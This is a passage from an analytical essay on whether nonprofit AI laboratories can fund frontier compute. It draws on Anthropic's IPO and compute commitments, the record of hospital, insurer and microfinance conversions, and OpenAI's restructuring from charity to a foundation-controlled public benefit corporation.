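Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could list its shares, so its capital needs are unusually well documented. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the prospectus includes $542 billion to $567 billion of commitments for future compute and infrastructure. She also describes leases for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic, and a series of deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns many Nvidia chips.

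| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, for one to 20 years | $417 billion |
| Capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion |
| SpaceX, through 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Five-year data-centre leases, before interest | $125.2 billion |

If none of these overlap, they total $788 billion to $813 billion, consistent with Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. If the first two rows already include some of the SpaceX deals or leases, the total is lower. The SpaceX deals alone would cost an average of about $2.7 billion a month from May 2026 to the end of 2029 if Anthropic used all the capacity they allow.

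Anthropic sold shares to help meet these commitments. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company had raised $81.3 billion, which beat the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. That figure covers the 980 million shares in the original offering. The banks that handled the sale also used their full option on another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold some of their shares received the rest. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to suppliers and other technology companies, which brought total sales to $119.5 billion and Anthropic's part to about $117.6 billion before fees.

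EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so the company raised the $119.5 billion by selling about 8% of itself. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which makes an operating surplus of about $1.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 16 years to earn what it raised in November. Investors paid so much because they expect profits to grow.

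Even so, the money covers less than a third of the commitments. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it would have had about $249 billion afterwards if it had spent nothing in between. The rest has to come from future customers. Suppliers are willing to sign because shareholders will lose their money first if there are too few customers. A nonprofit with the same contracts would have no shareholders to take the first loss.

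Finance does not seem to be holding Anthropic back. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues, mainly from Anthropic's expansion, that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Developers also have to wait for construction, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A nonprofit competing with Anthropic would run short of money long before construction became the constraint.

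### OpenAI since it began selling shares

OpenAI has raised money on a similar scale. In March 2026 it closed a $122 billion private round at a valuation of $852 billion. EconoTimes reports that its latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, lowered from an earlier figure. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion, and had a much larger operating loss, although the two companies' accounts are not strictly comparable. OpenAI more often buys its own chips and servers, so it needs more money up front.

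OpenAI has promised to spend even more than Anthropic. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By early 2026 the company was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, but either is far more than any charity could afford.

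### Whether customers could have paid

The strongest reason to doubt that a frontier developer needs shareholders is that its customers now pay for so much of its costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. By Mowshowitz's figures, the company reached the frontier after using up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors.

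A government, or a few of the richest donors together, could find $10 billion for a project they considered important. On this view, the gap is much smaller than Anthropic's fundraising makes it look.

But investors put the money in before anybody knew that $10 billion would be enough, or that Anthropic would be the company to succeed. You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. Nobody could have borrowed much against that growth in advance. Investors who back several laboratories can make up for the failures with the profits from one success, while donors get no money back even from a laboratory that succeeds.

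A nonprofit that survived its early years and had a product as popular as Anthropic's could probably pay for most of its everyday computing from sales. It would still struggle to guarantee hundreds of billions of dollars in future payments.

### What donors have given

No nonprofit AI developer has raised money on this scale from gifts. In 2024 OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from its other donors. The total was roughly $135 million, less than a seventh of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. Anthropic now spends about $135 million on compute every 30 hours, so the full $1 billion would cover about nine days of its compute.

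These early gifts are a poor guide to what donors could provide today, when many more people take AI seriously and some have become very rich from it. Total charitable giving is a more generous measure. Americans gave about $592.5 billion to all causes in 2024, including churches, universities, hospitals and food banks, according to the annual *Giving USA* report. At its current rate of spending, Anthropic alone would need nearly 7% of that total for compute, or about 27% if that spending grew fourfold again over the next year.

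### A billion dollars over five years

A simple example compares the growth of a nonprofit's surplus with the growth of training costs. The nonprofit starts with $1 billion, earns 20% a year and reinvests everything. A frontier training run also costs $1 billion at the start, and its cost then rises 2.4-fold a year under the older estimate or 3.5-fold under the current one. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

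| Year | The nonprofit's funds | Cost of a run, rising 2.4-fold | Cost of a run, rising 3.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 14 | 43 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 33 | 150 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 80 | 525 |

At the current rate, the nonprofit can afford only a third of a run after one year and about 0.5% of one after five. Debt helps a little. If the nonprofit could borrow a dollar at 8% for each dollar of its own, its money would grow by 32% a year and it would have about $8 billion to spend at the end of the five years, half of it borrowed.

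Training costs may well not reach $525 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute in frontier training runs. The largest runs are therefore taking a growing share of the world's new chips, which can't continue forever. If their share stayed constant, their compute would grow 2.5-fold a year and, as chips improved, their cost would grow about 1.7-fold. At that rate, the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 billion to about $13 billion in five years.

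That is still five times what the nonprofit would have without debt, but a laboratory with $8 billion to spend and one large donor might afford a $13 billion run. No donor could make up the difference if the run cost $525 billion. How much the nonprofit form handicaps a developer therefore depends heavily on how long costs keep growing at their present rate.

### Whether a follower could catch up cheaply

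A nonprofit might avoid most of this expense by letting companies pay for each advance and reproducing it later for much less. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could correctly answer 75% of the questions on an advanced biology, chemistry and physics exam for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

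However, these are prices for using a finished model, and the nonprofit would have to train its own. Prices can also fall because sellers accept less profit. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra when they are first to reach a level of performance, until competition forces them to stop. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold a year after two years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the longer study behind their article, covers mathematics, science and games of skill, which are easier to score than most paid work.

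It is possible to estimate how far behind a follower would be. Let c be the factor by which the cost of a frontier run rises each year, g the factor by which the nonprofit's funds grow, and f the factor by which the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls. After T years, the nonprofit has g^T to spend. Matching the frontier of L years earlier costs c^(T−L)/f^L. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives

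L = T × ln(c/g) / ln(cf).

With c at 3.5, g at 1.2 and T at 5, the lag depends on f. A cautious assumption is that only better chips make training cheaper, so f is 1.49. A very optimistic one is that the cost of training falls as fast as the price of use, so f is 13.

| Yearly fall in the cost of training to a fixed level | Lag after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 3.2 years |
| 13-fold | 1.4 years |

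The objection is therefore a good one, since a laboratory with about 0.5% of the money needed for a frontier run might be only a year and a half to three years behind. But as long as frontier costs grow faster than its funds, it falls another three to eight months behind every year. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes the nonprofit spends everything it has on one successful run, with nothing left for staff, experiments or a second attempt.

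A lag of this length would not matter much for some purposes. A laboratory two years behind could still study why models behave badly, publish its methods and offer a model to schools or hospitals that distrusted the companies. But it would have no direct say in how developers test and release the most capable models, and OpenAI's founders wanted a leading laboratory.

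## When and why nonprofits convert

A nonprofit that cannot raise enough money can convert, which means changing to for-profit form or transferring its business to a for-profit company. Cutler and Horwitz (2000), in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*, counted 330 conversions between 1970 and 1995 among about 5,000 private nonprofit hospitals in the United States. Usually, a hospital company buys the buildings and the business. The nonprofit uses the money to pay off its debts and gives the rest to other charitable work, often through a grant-making foundation.

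### Three explanations

A nonprofit may convert because it needs to invest more than gifts and loans will cover. On this explanation, the organisation is sound, has more customers than it can serve, and wants to raise money from shareholders to expand.

A less flattering explanation is that insiders want to take the surplus as cash instead of perquisites. If so, they gain more from converting as the surplus grows, and conversion should follow rising profits, even at an organisation that already has all the capital it can use.

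Financial distress is the third possibility. A nonprofit that is losing money and cannot repay its lenders may have to choose between selling to a company and closing.

| | Need for investment | Insiders' gain | Financial distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances beforehand | Sound, with more demand than capacity | Profits rising | Losses or heavy debt |
| Where the new money goes | New capacity | Insiders | Old debts and overdue repairs |
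| Insiders afterwards | Usually stay | Hold shares or receive large payments | Often lose their jobs |
| Effect of a large gift | Removes the reason to convert | Gives insiders more to cash out | Delays or prevents conversion |

Distress and the need for investment are hard to tell apart, because a hospital with old equipment and no credit fits both. Financial accounts from several years before the conversion would help distinguish them, since a hospital that needs money to grow should have been covering its costs. Checking whether insiders gained would require records of who received shares, what they paid, and whether the buyers' money went into the organisation or to people selling their own stakes. The motives can also coincide. A board may sell because the hospital needs a new building while its managers look forward to their share options.

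### A promise with a way out

Nonprofit status reassures customers only if the founder cannot take the profits later. Otherwise a founder could charge a nonprofit's higher prices for years, then convert and keep the accumulated surplus. Customers who foresee this will pay less from the start, even if no conversion ever happens.

An extension of Glaeser and Shleifer's example, which they did not publish themselves, shows how much less. Let x be the chance that the founder can convert after the sale and take the surplus in cash. A dollar of surplus is worth a full dollar to the founder if the conversion succeeds and d dollars if it fails, so on average it is worth

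d + x(1 − d).

With d at 0.8 and an even chance of converting, a dollar is worth an expected 90 cents to the founder. The founder now cuts costs until 0.9/√E = 1, which raises effort from 0.64 to 0.81.

| Chance of converting | Cost-cutting effort | Amount buyers take off the price | Founder's gain, if S = 2 | Founder's gain, if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.216 | 7.616 |
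| 50% | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.152 | 8.352 |
| Certain | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

A nonprofit that is certain to convert behaves exactly like a company. When S is 2, even a selfish founder does best if conversion is impossible, and should welcome a law that forbids it. If S later grows to 10, the same founder would gain 1.384 from the law's repeal. A founder's early support for restrictions is therefore poor evidence of what they will want once the business is valuable, so someone else has to hold the power to lift those restrictions.

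### The legal locks

American law gives that power mainly to state officials and courts. The basic rule is that charitable assets, including the proceeds of a sale, stay dedicated to charity. If donors attached conditions to their gifts, a judge may have to approve the change in a *cy pres* ("as near as possible") proceeding. The judge must find that the donor had a broad charitable intent, that changed circumstances have made the original use obsolete, impossible or impractical, and that the new use is as close as possible to the original.

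The buyer also has to pay fair value, because a lower price would transfer charitable wealth to private owners. If insiders profit improperly, the IRS may force the parties to undo the deal. State attorneys general review many of these transfers, but Cutler and Horwitz found that some states reviewed them far more rigorously than others.

State review seems to matter most when the state can block a conversion. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana tracked state laws on hospital conversions from 1990 to 2020 in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (2024). Fewer hospitals converted where the attorney general or another state agency had to approve the conversion, or where the state required a permit for major investments and changes of ownership. Rules that only required advance notice, allowed public hearings or provided for later monitoring made no detectable difference.

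Even a strong lock on a nonprofit's assets protects the money rather than the activity. Suppose a patient chose a nonprofit hospital because nobody there could profit from skimping on care. If the hospital is sold to a company at a fair price, a foundation will have a large endowment, but the patient's next operation will be in a for-profit hospital. The fair price stops the founder from pocketing the value built up under the nonprofit's promise, but it does not keep that promise in force.

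### Getting round the locks with a low price

Insiders can still cash out if they buy the business for less than it is worth. Let V be its true value and u the fraction by which the price falls short. By converting, the insiders gain uV in cash. If they had stayed, they could have enjoyed the same value as perquisites, worth dV to them. Conversion pays if

u > d.

With d at 0.8, the insiders would have to underpay by more than 80%, which even an inattentive regulator might notice. But Choi assumes that perquisites become harder to extract as they grow, so the average dollar of perquisites is worth less to insiders in a more valuable business. If it is worth only 10 cents, any discount above 10% would be enough, and honest valuers can easily disagree by that much. The fair-value rule is therefore weakest for the most valuable nonprofits, although insiders who receive only some of the shares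 would need a larger discount.

A fast-growing business is easier to undervalue. A valuer who works from last year's profits will price it too low if it is about to grow tenfold, and insiders who know the growth is coming have no reason to disclose it. OpenAI's restructuring raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

Competing bids are one safeguard, and outside companies seem to have paid reasonable prices for hospitals. In *Hospital Conversions*, Sloan, Taylor and Conover (2000) studied ten deals in North and South Carolina and estimated each buyer's yearly return. In five of the seven sales to for-profit companies, the return was below the buyer's cost of capital, the rate it had to pay its lenders and shareholders. The buyer of Hilton Head Hospital could expect to lose 1.8% a year, with a cost of capital of 6.8%.

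The bargains went to buyers without shareholders. Wake County transferred its public hospitals to a new nonprofit to avoid a for-profit buyer, and the terms implied a return of 253% a year. A public hospital authority leased another hospital at an implied return of 196%. These estimates depend on decades of projected profits, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between these deals and those with for-profit buyers is enormous. Gertler and Kuan (2004), in *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, also concluded from sale prices that the market was competitive and that nonprofit hospitals did not sell too cheaply.

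This evidence is less reassuring when insiders are the buyers, or when a nonprofit moves its business into its own subsidiary, because there may be no rival bidder to show what the business is worth.

### Why hospitals converted

Judging by their timing, hospital conversions were probably driven more by fear of falling profits than by rising profits. Cutler and Horwitz found five to ten a year in the 1970s. In 1984 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay hospitals a set amount for each admission, and executives worried that their revenue would fall. There were 29 conversions in 1986. By 1988 the new system had done less damage than executives feared, and conversions dropped to between eight and ten a year. They rose sharply again in the 1990s, to 44 in 1995, as insurers that bargained hard over prices became more common.

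Most of the converting hospitals were also financially weak. Cutler and Horwitz describe the typical one as small and short of money. In the Carolinas, six of the ten hospitals had faced a real threat of closure, and in every case people involved told Sloan and colleagues that the aim of converting was to keep the hospital financially viable. Herpfer and colleagues, whose sample includes public hospitals, found that 509 of 5,064 hospitals became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. Before converting, these hospitals tended to be smaller and in worse financial shape than the rest.

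Distress does not always lead to a sale, however, since weak nonprofit hospitals attract buyers less often than weak for-profit ones. Lewellen and colleagues observed insiders leaving after nonprofit takeovers, which is some evidence against the idea that managers usually arrange these deals for their own benefit, though generous severance could make leaving attractive.

The motives were more mixed at the two large hospitals in Cutler and Horwitz's case studies. Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, was making a profit of about 5% when it sold itself to the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA) in 1985 for about $265 million. Its directors were mostly businessmen, and several saw a choice between having a hospital and having a hospital plus cash. They also liked HCA's promise of capital. HCA kept that promise, and Wesley's buildings and equipment, worth about $80 million in 1985, grew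 in value by about $50 million the next year.

The nonprofit that ran Presbyterian and St. Luke's hospitals in Denver had about $45 million of debt and worried about its access to capital. In 1985 it sold the hospitals to a company called AMI, which invested nearly $100 million in them over five years. But AMI had borrowed heavily for its own buyout and had to stop work on a half-built patient tower. In 1991 doctors and former board members set up a new nonprofit and bought the hospitals back, using a $30 million grant and a $30 million loan from the foundation endowed by the first sale. By 1995 this nonprofit and its merger partner owed about $350 million and had raised executive salaries by 20% to 33%. That year they put their hospitals into a joint venture with HCA's successor, Columbia/HCA.

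The Denver hospitals ran short of capital both as nonprofits and as for-profits, because a company that borrows too much can end up as short of capital as a nonprofit.

### Insurers that were worth billions

The Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers, all once nonprofits, are a better place to look for insiders' gain because several were large and profitable when they converted. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public in 1993. It initially set aside nothing for charity, arguing that the parent was still a nonprofit. Regulators and consumer groups objected, and in 1996 the completed conversion endowed two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3 billion in total.

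Maryland's insurance commissioner went further in 2003 and blocked the $1.37 billion sale of CareFirst, another Blue Cross insurer, to WellPoint. He objected to the price and to the bonuses that CareFirst's executives stood to receive. The proposed sale looks much more like cashing out than the hospital sales do, and CareFirst stayed a nonprofit because an official had the power to refuse.

State officials who protect charitable assets from insiders may still be tempted to use them for the state's own spending. When New York's Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, the state legislature directed 95% of the proceeds to a public fund, which helped pay for health workers' raises, and the other 5% to a new charitable foundation.

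### Lenders that became banks

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many started as charities, and their need for capital was unusually clear. A charity generally may not take deposits, so it has to fund every new loan from donors, other lenders or past surpluses. The founders of BancoSol in Bolivia created it in 1992 out of the nonprofit lender PRODEM so that it could take deposits and reach far more borrowers.

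The Mexican lender Compartamos began as a charity in 1990, moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000 to reach more capital, and became a bank in 2006. In 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares on the stock market for roughly $450 million. These were existing shares, so the bank received none of the money for new loans. Much of it went to the founding charity and other development organisations, but directors, managers and private investors also made fortunes. Compartamos was charging its borrowers more than 80% a year at the time. The 2000 conversion fits the need for investment, and the 2007 sale fits the prediction that owners will cash out when profits are high.

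Eldar is more favourable to such lenders. He credits Compartamos and BancoSol with an important role in widening access to credit, and argues that a lender can learn what each poor customer can manage by doing business with them, and fit its help to that. He assumes in his model that the owner cares at least somewhat about the quality of that help. An owner who cares only about profit could use the same knowledge to work out how much each borrower can bear to pay.

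### Mission and quality afterwards

Conversions have left some charities very rich. The Wesley sale gave the Kansas Health Foundation about $200 million, and by 1996 the foundation had $377 million. Whether a sold hospital kept to its old mission depended partly on what the seller got in writing. Cutler and Horwitz found that selling boards often relied on promises that were unwritten or too vague to enforce, such as keeping an emergency room open. The Carolina sellers did better, since nine of their ten agreements set a minimum amount of care for people who could not pay or named an area whose residents the hospital had to accept.

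In the large study most favourable to conversion, Joynt, Orav and Jha found that little changed for patients. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, a difference of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.1; Healio 2014). The researchers could not link conversion to any change in death rates, other measures of quality or the share of poor patients. Jha concluded that profit status is a distraction for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

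The data came from Medicare, so they contain little information about younger or uninsured patients. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* adds that the researchers had no reliable measure of charity care, and that nobody knows whether the higher margins came from lower costs or from higher prices for private insurers.

Studies of earlier conversions are less reassuring. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that in the first one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, more patients died, staffing fell and profits rose markedly. Quality declined much less after that, and hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan) found no change in deaths inside the hospital but more complications from pneumonia,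 and cites other research that found more deaths after patients went home. Public reporting on hospital quality expanded between these studies and the later one. That may be why the later conversions did less harm, since nonprofit form should matter less when outsiders can see how patients fare.

Herpfer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of for-profit form from the troubles that lead hospitals to convert. They used the state veto laws as an instrument, reasoning that a new law makes conversion less likely without otherwise changing how a hospital treats patients. Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer Medicaid patients and did more profitable surgery, and their patients were less satisfied. Overall profitability did not improve, because the hospitals paid more tax and received less public support.

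The hospitals mostly cut services that a nonprofit hospital must provide to keep its tax exemption. Tax law may therefore have sustained these services as much as the ban on distributing profits did, and a government could in principle pay a company to provide them. Some of the cuts may also have come from public hospitals, which made up about a quarter of the conversions in the sample. California Healthline's *Uncompensated Care Linked to Hospital Profit Status Changes* reported a large drop in unpaid care when public hospitals became for-profit. Sloan and colleagues found no significant drop when private nonprofit hospitals in Tennessee converted.

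Comparing a converted hospital with its neighbours can miss part of the effect of conversion, because the neighbours may change too. In Wichita, Wesley's profits rose to between 10% and 15% after Columbia took it over in 1993. Cutler and Horwitz suspect that much of this came from moving patients to a separate rehabilitation hospital, for which Medicare paid a second time. The city's two Catholic nonprofit hospitals then merged and expanded their own rehabilitation units, and their combined profits rose from between 1% and 2% to 7%. Between 1985 and 1995 the number of rehabilitation beds in the area more than tripled, which may have helped some patients. A study that compared Wesley with the Catholic hospitals would have underestimated the effect of its conversion.

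## OpenAI's path from charity to share-issuing company

OpenAI's conversion took six years and was only partial, since a charity still appoints the company's directors. During those years, the rights to income, votes and sale proceeds passed to new holders.

| Structure | Income | Votes for directors | Proceeds of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, from 2015 | Nobody | Directors chose their own successors | Stay in charity |
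| Capped-profit subsidiary, from 2019 | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the charity | The charity's board | Investors and employees up to the cap, then the charity |
| Plan of December 2024, later dropped | Shareholders, with the charity as one of them | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| PBC, since October 2025 | Shareholders, including the charity | The charity | Shareholders, if the charity approves the sale |

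### A charity without shares

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in December 2015. Its certificate, which OpenAI (2017) included in its registration with California's charity regulator, describes a non-stock corporation, so OpenAI had no shares to sell. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's articles commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not to "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

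Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### How the return cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and give employees a share of its profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The charity's board managed the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on its members. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

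OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Any returns above the cap belonged to the charity.

Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. The table gives the split in millions of dollars.

| Payoff without a cap | Investor, 100-fold cap | Charity, 100-fold cap | Investor, 20-fold cap | Charity, 20-fold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
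| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

Until the payoff reaches the cap, the investor keeps every extra dollar and has as much reason to want costs cut as any other shareholder. A 100-fold cap therefore ordinarily does little to weaken the profit incentive. It mainly determines who gets the money if the company succeeds on a scale that almost no company has.

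But the right to that money can be worth a great deal in advance. Suppose the stake has a 90% chance of paying nothing, a 9% chance of paying $500 million and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Without a cap, it is worth $145 million on average. With a 100-fold cap, the investor's part is worth $55 million and the charity's is worth $90 million, even though the charity has a 99% chance of getting nothing. An investor would pay more than twice as much for the stake without the cap. A cap therefore makes it harder to raise money, and investors gain a lot when it is removed.

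### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They did not need to consult any investor, including Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion.

The board had full voting control of OpenAI, but it did not control the staff or the computers, which were in Microsoft's data centres. Within days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft offered to hire him and to match the pay of any employees who followed. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. If they had left, the board would still have controlled the company, but few people would have remained to run it.

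Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The people who could have defended the board's decision from inside the company therefore had a financial reason to oppose it.

The employees' shares may not have been decisive. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors gave them almost no explanation for firing him. The board might have kept more of its staff if it had described specific misconduct. The episode is still strong evidence that the right to choose a company's leaders can be hard to use when the holders of its income and computing power are free to leave.

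Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July. The legal structure had not changed, but investors now had reason to worry about a board that could dismiss the chief executive without their consent, and the board knew it could do little alone.

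### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, news broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control and take billions of dollars in equity. That December, OpenAI announced its plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business, while the charity would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors providing as much money as it needed wanted conventional shares.

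The charity would have become a minority shareholder. Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. The Not For Private Gain campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) put this at 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the higher valuation then under discussion.

Investors had made their money partly conditional on a restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, said the round could shrink to $30 billion or less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. These terms put billions of dollars at risk if OpenAI kept its existing structure, but they do not prove that it had no alternative, because OpenAI had agreed to them.

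Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. OpenAI's critics had been pressing both of them to intervene. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, a change Jennings's office attributes to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it was complying with the law and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were fairly presented.

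The reversal did not preserve everything the first plan would have removed. In its follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the subsidiary's operating agreement had required its managers to put the charitable mission first. A PBC's directors would have no such duty unless its certificate of incorporation imposed one. OpenAI had also made clear that it would remove the caps on profits.

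### What the October 2025 deal contains

The deal that closed on 28 October 2025 replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27%, then worth about $135 billion.

New share sales reduce those percentages for any holder who does not buy more. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, and the Foundation received none of the new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth $190 billion. Its critics still put the stake at 26% in July.

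The Foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI calls the additional equity significant but has not published the number of shares.

Microsoft received shares, and Fortune reported that it also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's access by declaring that it had built AGI. An independent panel now has to verify such a declaration. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights as OpenAI's cloud provider and lifted a 2019 restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

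### Class N shares and the safety committee

The Foundation controls the Group through a separate set of Class N shares. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares let the Foundation appoint and remove the Group's directors and veto changes to the company's mission, the sale of the company or its main assets, and the issue of more Class N shares. The Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

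Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although Not For Private Gain notes that they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation has 26%, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to vote for a removal, so Microsoft could block one by not voting. Shareholders could remove a director they consider too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

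Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. The sale would remove any financial reason for it to favour profit over the mission. But it would also lose the votes it could use to oppose removing directors, and two-thirds of the remaining shareholders could then dismiss them over its objection.

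Safety decisions have stronger protection. When safety or security is at issue, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions or stop a release, even if a model satisfies the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's decisions take effect through a contract with the company.

The limits of that power are unclear. For the committee's authority, the memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A decision to release a dangerous model plainly concerns safety, but lobbying against a safety law might not count as a safety matter. Not For Private Gain criticized the lack of an explicit requirement to put the mission first in such cases.

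OpenAI had earlier said that AGI was explicitly reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit now has no special right over AGI beyond its safety powers and its control of the board.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

California and Delaware each agreed not to oppose the deal on conditions that largely overlap. Besides the terms on control and safety, OpenAI must:

- keep a majority of independent directors on the Group's board, as that board itself judges independence;
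- publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year;
- let the Foundation use the company's research, models and staff without charge when it reasonably needs them;
- send senior company officials to meet California's attorney general every quarter if asked, and make members of a Foundation committee available twice a year.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any material reduction in its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to seek a court order before the Foundation agrees, which is more useful than suing after the deal is complete.

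OpenAI also had to adopt its 2018 Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be more binding.

The two states can now supervise less of the business than when the charity managed all of it. They may supervise the part they still oversee more closely, because OpenAI has to report to them without being asked. California can take disputes over its memorandum to a state court in San Francisco. Neither state can make the Group's directors put the mission first in ordinary commercial decisions.

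### Whether the charity got a fair price

Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion, and was giving them up for far less than they were worth. Transformer reported that he thought a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the shares.

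The example of the capped investor shows how that could be true, even though press reports in 2023 put the charity's direct stake at only about 2%. In the example, the charity's right to everything above the cap was worth $90 million, or 62% of the total. If it had exchanged that right for 26% of an uncapped stake, it would have had $37.7 million.

The answer depends almost entirely on the chance of extreme success. If the chance of the $10 billion payoff were 0.1% instead of 1%, the old right would be worth $9 million and the 26% stake about $14 million. Their values are equal when the chance is roughly 0.2%. People who expect OpenAI to build something that transforms the economy will therefore think the charity lost badly, while those who expect it to be a very successful but otherwise ordinary software company will think the charity did well.

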